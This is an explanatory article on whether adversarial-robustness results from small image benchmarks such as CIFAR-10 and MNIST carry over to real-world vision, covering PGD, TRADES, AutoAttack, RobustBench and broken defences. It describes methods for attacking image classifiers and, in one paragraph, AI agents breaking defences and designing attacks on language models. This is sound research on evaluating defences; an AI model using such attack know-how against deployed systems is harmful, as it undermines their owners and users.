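# Low-resolution image benchmarks and whether their adversarial robustness results hold in real-world vision

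## Small image benchmarks and what they measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The best classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that a change too slight for most people to notice can make such a network give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose to make a model misclassify it, and adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such inputs. Most research on adversarial robustness uses very small pictures, usually from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

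A model may still classify 70% of these images of frogs and trucks correctly after an attack. What a carmaker or a hospital that wants software to read X-rays can conclude from that depends on what the 70% measures, which images were tested, and which part of the result is expected to hold elsewhere.

### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. In image research, the attacker may usually alter every pixel, but only within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A norm measures the size of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value can change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

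These budgets allow quite different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change all of them by about 2.3/255 each, or change a single value by half its range and leave the rest alone. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR sets, and a tighter $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true label.

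*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) distinguishes white-box attacks, which use the model's internal parameters, from black-box attacks, which only send it inputs and read its outputs. A transfer attack needs neither the target's parameters nor its outputs, because the attacker builds it on one model and uses it on another. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners keep the parameters secret. The standard benchmarks nevertheless assume white-box access and limit only the attacker's budget.

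Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. If a model gets nine of ten test images right when they are clean and six right after the attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The image it got wrong when clean also counts as wrong under attack, because making no change is within the budget. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. In this example, the attack overturned three of nine correct answers, or 33%, but dividing all four wrong answers by all ten images gives 40%.

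Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers use attacks, which search for a change that makes the model wrong. A failed search is weak evidence that no such change exists. If one attack overturns three answers on ten images and leaves the model at 60%, a better attack might overturn a fourth and lower it to 50%. As Croce and colleagues point out, robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and how close it is depends on the attack.

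### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its own training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$; $\theta$ is the model's parameters; $\delta$ is the attacker's change, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes; and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low under these worst-case changes.

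The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. With these settings, a colour value that starts at 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. In practice, the attack starts from a random point inside the budget. The older fast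 gradient sign method takes a single step of this kind, with a step size equal to the whole budget.

Resistance tends to cost clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts: the natural error, which is the share of clean images the model gets wrong, and the boundary error, which is the share it gets right but which lie so near the edge of their class that an allowed change can push them over. For the ten images above, the robust error of 40% is a natural error of 10% plus a boundary error of 30%. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

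$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(X), Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} L\big(f(X), f(X')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images $X$ with labels $Y$. The second penalises the model $f$ when its output on some image $X'$ within the budget differs from its output on the clean image, whether or not either output is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes this penalty as the largest KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term counts. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean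 accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

### AutoAttack

A poor choice of step size or loss in PGD can make a weak model look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes that choice with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning. AutoAttack has become the standard way to measure robust accuracy.

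- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps twice as long as the budget and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. It then resumes from the best point it has found.
- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss** deals with overconfident models. Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. When one probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can bring this about just by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes no answer. The DLR loss divides one gap between logits by another, so the constant cancels. AutoAttack aims this loss at nine wrong classes in turn.
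- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, where APGD looks for the greatest loss inside a fixed budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and so can catch models whose gradients are useless or misleading.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks are combined because a single attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. One CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4% and the four together to 18.5%. The strongest attack was usually APGD with the DLR loss on CIFAR-10 and Square Attack on MNIST. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. A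 determined opponent would write an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence with knowledge of how it works.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
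| Downsampled ImageNets | 16 × 16, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 | 1,000 | same images as ImageNet |
| ImageNet | varied, usually resized to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation |
| MedMNIST v2, flat images | 28 × 28, later also up to 224 × 224 | 2 to 14 per set | 708,069 in twelve sets |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | signs from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 | 43 | 51,840, of which 12,630 test |

MNIST, the oldest of these benchmarks, contains handwritten digits, each in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels (Idiap, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*). LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, recommend it to people who want to try out methods with little effort on preparing data. CIFAR-10 takes its images from a collection of 80 million tiny images, and its test set has exactly 1,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same image size and total number of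 images but divides them among 100 finer classes, which leaves 500 training images per class (*ASP*, 2023).

That makes CIFAR a poor miniature of ImageNet, since the two differ in classes and number of images as well as in resolution. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, removed two of those differences by shrinking every ImageNet picture and keeping all 1,000 classes. (Tiny ImageNet, another common stand-in, has only 200 classes with 500 images each.)

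MedMNIST takes the same approach to medical images. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) collected twelve sets of flat images, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, retinal scans and ultrasound, and six sets of three-dimensional scans, and shrank them all to 28 pixels a side. The chest X-rays were originally 1,024 by 1,024, so the small versions have less than a thousandth as many pixels. The breast ultrasound set originally had separate labels for normal, benign and malignant cases, but Yang and colleagues combined normal and benign because the images were now so small. They warn that the collection is not for clinical use, since the reduced images may no longer show the disease. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) notes that larger versions now exist at 64, 128 and 224 pixels. The sets also vary greatly in size, and the breast ultrasound test set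 has only 156 images, so a single image changes the accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is closer to its application because its small images came from a camera in a moving car. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, cropped the signs from about ten hours of daytime video and kept 30 images of each physical sign, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 signs. Each file contains one sign with a narrow border, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the dataset. GTSRB therefore tests only classification, whereas software in a car must first find the sign in the whole frame, which was 1,360 by 1,024 pixels in these recordings.

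### What might carry over

A robustness result on a small image benchmark can carry over to real-world vision in at least three senses, and evidence for one may not support another. The score carries over if 70% robust accuracy on the benchmark means about 70% in real-world vision. The ranking carries over if the better of two methods on the benchmark is also the better one in real-world vision. The general finding carries over if, for example, adversarial training helps in both settings, regardless of the scores or which variant does best.

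To show that a robustness score carries over to a second dataset, researchers have to train the same method on that dataset and test it under a matching threat model. For a claim about a clinic or a road, the second dataset must also consist of images the system will meet there, and the threat model must describe what an attacker there could do. Scores can drop sharply even between datasets with images of the same size. In Croce and Hein's tests at 8/255, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues scored 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100. Part of the drop comes from the harder task, since clean accuracy also fell, from 87.1% to 59.2%. But the CIFAR-100 model also kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack, 48% compared with 63% for the CIFAR-10 model.

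A general finding about a defense can hold across settings even if the size of the effect differs, as long as the direction is the same. Testing this requires comparing a defended model with an otherwise similar undefended one in each setting, using attacks strong enough that the defended model doesn't look better only because the attacks are weak. The size of the effect may still matter a great deal to a user. Zhang and colleagues measured a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy that had the same direction on both their datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST.

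Showing that a ranking holds across two datasets requires testing several methods on both. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on clean images and found that the ranking of learning rates, a training setting, stayed consistent across image sizes of 16, 32 and 64 pixels. They did not test robustness.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. A pair of methods counts as agreeing if both datasets rank the same method higher, and as disagreeing otherwise. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs (assuming no ties). It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

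Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and MNIST models from TRADES, Mądry and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (2020), and Jang and colleagues (2019). The $\ell_\infty$ budget was about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Method | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.1% | 92.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | 41.4% | 91.4% |
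| Jang and colleagues | 35.0% | 88.0% |

The four methods form six pairs, and five of these rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In the sixth, Mądry's model beats Ding's on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on MNIST. Kendall's tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In this case the ranking largely carries over between the benchmarks, but the scores are very different.

The tau of 0.67 is weak evidence that the two rankings agree. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders agree with a given ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Tau also depends on which methods are included. Replacing TRADES with a method that Wong and colleagues published in 2020, which scored 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and 82.9% on MNIST, lowers tau to 0, with three pairs agreeing and three disagreeing. Across all six methods that Croce and Hein tested on both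 datasets, tau is 0.33. The networks also differ between the two datasets, so some of the disagreement may come from architecture rather than training method. Finally, tau ignores margins. Mądry's model leads Wong's by less than one point on CIFAR-10, but a reversal there would count as much as one between TRADES and Jang's model, which are 18 points apart.

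## The case for small benchmarks: cost, control and repeatability

Comparing six methods on two datasets takes at least twelve trained networks, and a firmer estimate of Kendall's tau would take many more. A small research group can train that many on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but often not on ImageNet. Much of the case for small benchmarks follows from this difference. When experiments take little compute, researchers can repeat them and change one factor at a time, and outsiders can check them. Defenders of small benchmarks also treat them as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on easy images is unlikely to succeed on hard ones.

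### Cost

An ordinary training step runs a batch of images forward through the network, then backward to compute the gradient that updates the parameters. Adversarial training must first construct the attack, and each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. With the ten attack steps that Bartoldson and colleagues use, one training step takes about as much computation as eleven ordinary ones. This multiplier doesn't depend on the dataset, so it adds the most computation where ordinary training already requires a lot.

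Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with almost the same settings, using A100 graphics processors. Adversarial training took about two hours at most on CIFAR-10 and one to four days on ImageNet, at least 12 times as long. Their CIFAR-10 experiments needed 21 adversarially trained networks (seven architectures, three perturbation budgets each), or at most about 42 hours of training. The same 21 networks would take three to twelve weeks on ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues avoided some of that training by using ImageNet models that Salman and colleagues released in 2020.

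Researchers can use the time saved to repeat runs. Training depends on random choices, such as starting parameters and image order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. In the four days that one large ImageNet run takes, researchers could use the same hardware to train six methods on CIFAR-10 with eight seeds each.

Testing also takes less compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 1,000 randomly chosen images from ImageNet. With 1,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. Some groups have to limit computation even on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images, left out FAB, and cut the number of attack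 steps from 100 to 40. The smaller sample makes the measured robust accuracy noisier, and the weaker attack can only raise it.

The two-hour figure applies to networks of ordinary size. The models with the best CIFAR-10 scores are much larger, and the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that further gains would need far more computation.

### Rechecking published defences

Outside checks matter because many published defences have failed them. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the paper calls "obfuscated gradients", meaning they left the attacker without a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially,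 within the limits on the attacker that the original papers had set.

A typical case is a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it. Write the defended model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the clean-up step and $f$ is an ordinary classifier. If $g$ rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the image usually leaves $g(x)$ exactly as it was. The gradient is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But $g(x)$ must still look like $x$, or the classifier could not recognise the picture. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran $g$ as normal on the forward pass and treated it as if it had done nothing on the backward pass:

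$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the current image. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Against defences that make random choices, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Some other defences pass each image through a long internal loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode, so they rewrote the problem to avoid differentiating through the loop.

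Of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, four fell to 0% accuracy and two more to below 10%. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10. Both ImageNet defences fell to 0%, so their developers had made the same mistake despite using a larger dataset.

Athalye and colleagues also listed checks that anyone with access to a model can run. An attack with many steps should do better than an attack with one, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

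*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a convincing evaluation needs. The defender must state the threat model precisely, so that experiments can contradict the claim. The attacker should know everything about how the defence works except secrets that are easy to replace and that attackers can't extract, like a cryptographic key. Above all, the defender must try to break the defence with adaptive attacks. The paper considers existing attacks at their default settings insufficient, because researchers tuned them against older defences. It accepts that an attack that exceeds the stated budget may be useful research, but doesn't count it as refuting the defence.

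AutoAttack became popular in response to this advice, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), because it combines varied attacks with fixed settings. It is also, however, a set of existing attacks run at default settings, which is what Carlini and colleagues had warned against. RobustBench deals with this conflict by restricting which models may enter. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence, which closely match the sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found:

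- **Models with zero gradients**, for example because they round the input. Gradient attacks fail on them whether or not they are robust.
- **Models that make random choices while classifying.** The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering.** Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

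Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, since a good randomised defence cannot appear on it. They prefer this risk to listing scores that might be far too high, and they offer to lift the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, so the score does not depend on the developers' evaluation. They also publish the weights of most models in a common library. Before that, researchers usually tested new attacks on the same two public models per dataset, and some attacks may have become fitted to those two. AutoAttack flags results that look unreliable, and the maintainers then run adaptive attacks as well. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached next to the AutoAttack score. For the leading model in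 2021, the lowest accuracy was 66.56% and the AutoAttack score was 66.58%.

A shared test made weak defences easy to spot. On RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020, a defence from a paper accepted at ICLR that year kept 0.26% accuracy under attack, and one from the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision kept 0.28%, compared with 0% for an ordinary undefended network.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 in July 2026, and 30 on the ImageNet one. None of the 98 dates from after 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 by Amini and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so about 80% of its correct answers stay correct under attack. The leader in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from a month before Bunzel's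 count, lists a different model in first place, by Bartoldson and colleagues, with the same architecture.

These scores are still upper bounds, and later attacks have kept overturning earlier results. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review, describes two cases from 2025. Kassis and colleagues found that the apparent robustness of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes, collapsed once they computed its gradients correctly. RobustBench's rule against random choices would have excluded such defences. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, which the rules allow, can also hide its gradients under certain training settings. A model can therefore meet the entry rules and still mislead a gradient attack, though this does not mean that every TRADES score is wrong.

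Small images don't guarantee that other people can rerun an experiment. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that proposed image defences and came with code. After a few hours on each, they could reproduce only 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They do not claim that the other papers were wrong. This is a good argument for RobustBench's shared library, since an experiment that needs little compute is still of little use if its code no longer runs.

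Carlini, Rando and colleagues then had AI agents attack the defences, and counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The agent that did best on 24 simplified versions, written for teaching, broke 75% of them but only about 13% of 51 real implementations. (The paper's counts of real implementations broken vary from six to nine.) A newer model broke 54% of the simplified versions and 21% of the real ones. Each attempt cost at most a few dollars. These agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, so the success rates are probably a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but the experiments did not cover images. RobustBench leaves adaptive attacks out of its standard test because they take too much expert time. If agents can do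 that work cheaply, the maintainers will have less reason to exclude whole kinds of defence.

### Changing one factor at a time

Small benchmarks need little compute, which also makes it easier to find out why a method works or fails. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by training on a one-step attack but sometimes collapses without warning. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the model remained robust to the one-step attack.

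Pan followed a protocol from an earlier comparison of 21 methods. On CIFAR-10, every method trains the same kind of network for the same number of passes, with the same budget and the same split of the training images, and is then tested with AutoAttack on the full test set. Pan's own training method collapsed in two of four runs. The other two averaged 50.67% robust accuracy, but all four averaged 29.1%, so a single run could have made the method look either strong or useless.

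The remedy is to return to a running average of the network's parameters when robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Four runs with this rule averaged 50.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and none collapsed.

Pan then changed parts of the rule separately:

| Change to the rule (CIFAR-10) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Return to the average after a fall of 8 points | 50.61% |
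| Same seed, but wait for a fall of 10 points | 7.94% |
| Same seed, return at a fixed time and ignore the fall | 49.99% |
| Change the training loss after a fall, without returning to the average | 7.05% |

The second run was identical to the first until the 8-point rule took effect, so the threshold alone explains the difference between them. The third run shows that returning to the average at the right time can rescue the model without any detection. Each run took about an hour. On ImageNet, each would take one to four days, so all four would take four to sixteen days.

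Repeating runs with different seeds also shows which differences between methods are too small to trust. Three of the published fast methods in Pan's comparison, NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI, average 50.10%, 49.99% and 49.89% on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.18. Their order could easily change with a few new seeds.

Four seeds are still a small sample. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, because at that rate all four runs would avoid collapse about one time in twenty. Twenty runs without a collapse, which would take less than a day, would lower that limit to 14%. Pan also cites the size of the falls in robust accuracy as evidence. In healthy runs it never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6 points.

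A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 can identify what causes a result on that dataset, but a setting that works there may do harm on others. One term in Pan's training loss worked well on CIFAR-10 at a weight of 4. At the same weight, robust accuracy was only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so Pan had to reduce the weight to about 1 on both.

Small datasets can also test claims that come from large ones. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed, from experiments on ImageNet alone, that networks process images in increasingly similar ways as they become more robust. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet with four measures of similarity between the networks' internal activations. On CIFAR-10, only one of the four measures rose significantly with robustness when the networks saw ordinary images. The same was true on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so image size can't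 be the whole explanation. If Jones and colleagues had also trained on CIFAR-10, they could have found this limit for a small part of the cost.

### The small benchmark as a minimum test

Failure on small images may be informative even to people who doubt that success on them means much. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used this argument to defend MNIST, which many researchers considered too easy. Earlier work had produced separate MNIST models that resisted $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks (the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels), but no single model that resisted all three. When Tramèr and Boneh trained one model against all three, its accuracy was only about 50%. They concluded that researchers should not abandon MNIST yet, and that failure on such a simple dataset raises doubts about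 extending the same defences to harder tasks.

The argument is reasonable, but Tramèr and Boneh's explanation of the failure weakens it. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a model can resist small $\ell_\infty$ changes by applying a threshold. For example, if it treats every value below 0.5 as black, adding 0.3 to a black pixel has no effect. The threshold also flattens the model's response, which leaves $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks with little gradient to follow. These attacks therefore look weaker during training than they are, and the model never learns to resist them. Tramèr and Boneh discovered the weakness by using attacks that don't rely on gradients.

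Photographs have no such easy threshold. When Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks together, the increase in error was closer to the usual 5 to 10 points. The worst failure therefore occurred on MNIST, partly because of the feature that makes it easier to classify. MNIST is also easier than CIFAR-10 for resisting a single $\ell_\infty$ attack, but apparently not for training against several norms at once. A failure on a small dataset is evidence about a larger one only if the small one is easier in the respect that caused the failure.

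Carlini, Athalye and colleagues made a related argument about threat models in their 2019 guidance. Resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, they wrote, but a model that lacks the first will almost certainly lack the second. For some attackers this follows from the definition of robust accuracy. Let $R_S(f)$ be the robust accuracy of model $f$ against an attacker who can make any change in a set $S$. If a second attacker, with a set $T$, can make all of those changes and others besides, then

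$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; R_T(f) \le R_S(f)$$

because every change that defeats the model in $S$ is also available in $T$. A model with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 has 0% against anyone who can edit the image file at least that freely. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign can make changes far larger than 8/255, but cannot adjust each pixel separately, so neither set contains the other. The inequality then gives no answer, and only a separate test can. It also applies to one model on one set of images, and so it can't show that a method which fails on CIFAR-10 will fail on ImageNet.

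Even where the small task is easier in the relevant respect, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 new defences would work on a hard task, that 9 of those 10 pass an easy test, and that half of the other 90 also pass. Of the 54 that pass, 9 work on the hard task, or 17%. Of the 46 that fail, only one does, or 2%. The same pattern holds whenever nearly all the good defences and many of the bad ones pass the easy test. Researchers can then use the test to discard defences with little compute, but they still have to try the remaining ones on the harder task.

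Pan's comparison contains exceptions in both directions. Among the 19 published fast methods, NuAT has the highest average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%, and the lowest on CIFAR-100, at 14.4%. ELLE comes last on CIFAR-10, at 32.5%, but sixth on Tiny ImageNet, at 18.8%. Its CIFAR-10 runs had a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed, while its Tiny ImageNet runs differed by a fraction of a point. A researcher who used CIFAR-10 as a minimum test would have kept NuAT and discarded ELLE, although ELLE does better on both of the harder datasets.

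## The case against small benchmarks: what their scores leave out or distort

CIFAR-10 scores would have misled a researcher about only two of 19 methods, NuAT and ELLE, but critics of small benchmarks argue that the scores mislead more generally. Their oldest example is MNIST, where a model can resist attacks simply because the digits are almost purely black and white. A later criticism is that AutoAttack changes small images so crudely that a simple program can detect the attack. The most recent criticism is that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer look like the object in their label, so people get them wrong too.

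### MNIST as a precedent

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. These defences try to flag attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. They considered three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and one who knew everything about it. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, usually called C&W, which looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that produces a chosen wrong answer. An attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten detectors.

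Some of the detectors had worked only because of peculiarities of MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector used principal component analysis, which breaks each image down into a fixed set of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Attacked digits contained far more of the patterns that vary least than clean digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around each digit. Border pixels are almost always exactly 0, and an attack usually leaves some faint grey there. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector found no difference between attacked and clean ones.

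Feinman and colleagues' density detector measured how typical an image's internal activations were of the class the network chose. On MNIST, it caught C&W examples if the attacker did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time, so the method could not work there. Two other detectors, by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues, caught about 98% of C&W examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% only by also flagging 40% of clean images.

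Carlini and Wagner advised researchers not to rely on MNIST alone. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time, but thought harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved. Since then, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of 8/255 has risen from below 50% to 75%.

Small datasets don't explain all of these failures. Li and Li had tested their detector on ImageNet, and when Carlini and Wagner tried it on CIFAR-10, its first stage caught 56% of C&W examples and flagged 40% of clean images. Metzen and colleagues had used CIFAR-10, and their detector caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of C&W examples, with 28% false alarms. The detector that held up best, which switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes, caught more C&W examples on CIFAR-10 (95%) than on MNIST (75%). Testing against weak attacks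 was the more common problem, as it was for the ImageNet defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a year later.

### Why rounding nearly solves MNIST

The threshold that undermined Tramèr and Boneh's training against several norms is also why a high MNIST score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks can be misleading. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black), 8% are close to 1 (white), and the remaining 10% are spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. If a model rounds each pixel to black or white at 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which are about 7.5% of the total, or 59 of 784. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can flip only about 20. The digit is still legible after rounding, so clean accuracy hardly drops.

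Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed mathematically how much difference this can make. They compared two artificial datasets, each with two classes and $d$ values per image. In the Gaussian dataset, each image is its class's average plus Gaussian noise. In the binary dataset, every value is +1 or −1, and each image is its class's pattern with some signs flipped at random. They set the noise so that one training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy on either dataset.

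Robust accuracy is much harder to achieve on the Gaussian data. No learning method can do noticeably better than guessing if the number of training images $n$ satisfies

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the $\ell_\infty$ budget and $c$ is a constant. On the binary data, a single image is still enough, because the model can apply a threshold $T$ that turns every value of 0 or more into +1 and every other value into −1. For any change $\delta$ within the budget,

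$$T(x+\delta) = x \quad \text{if } \varepsilon < 1$$

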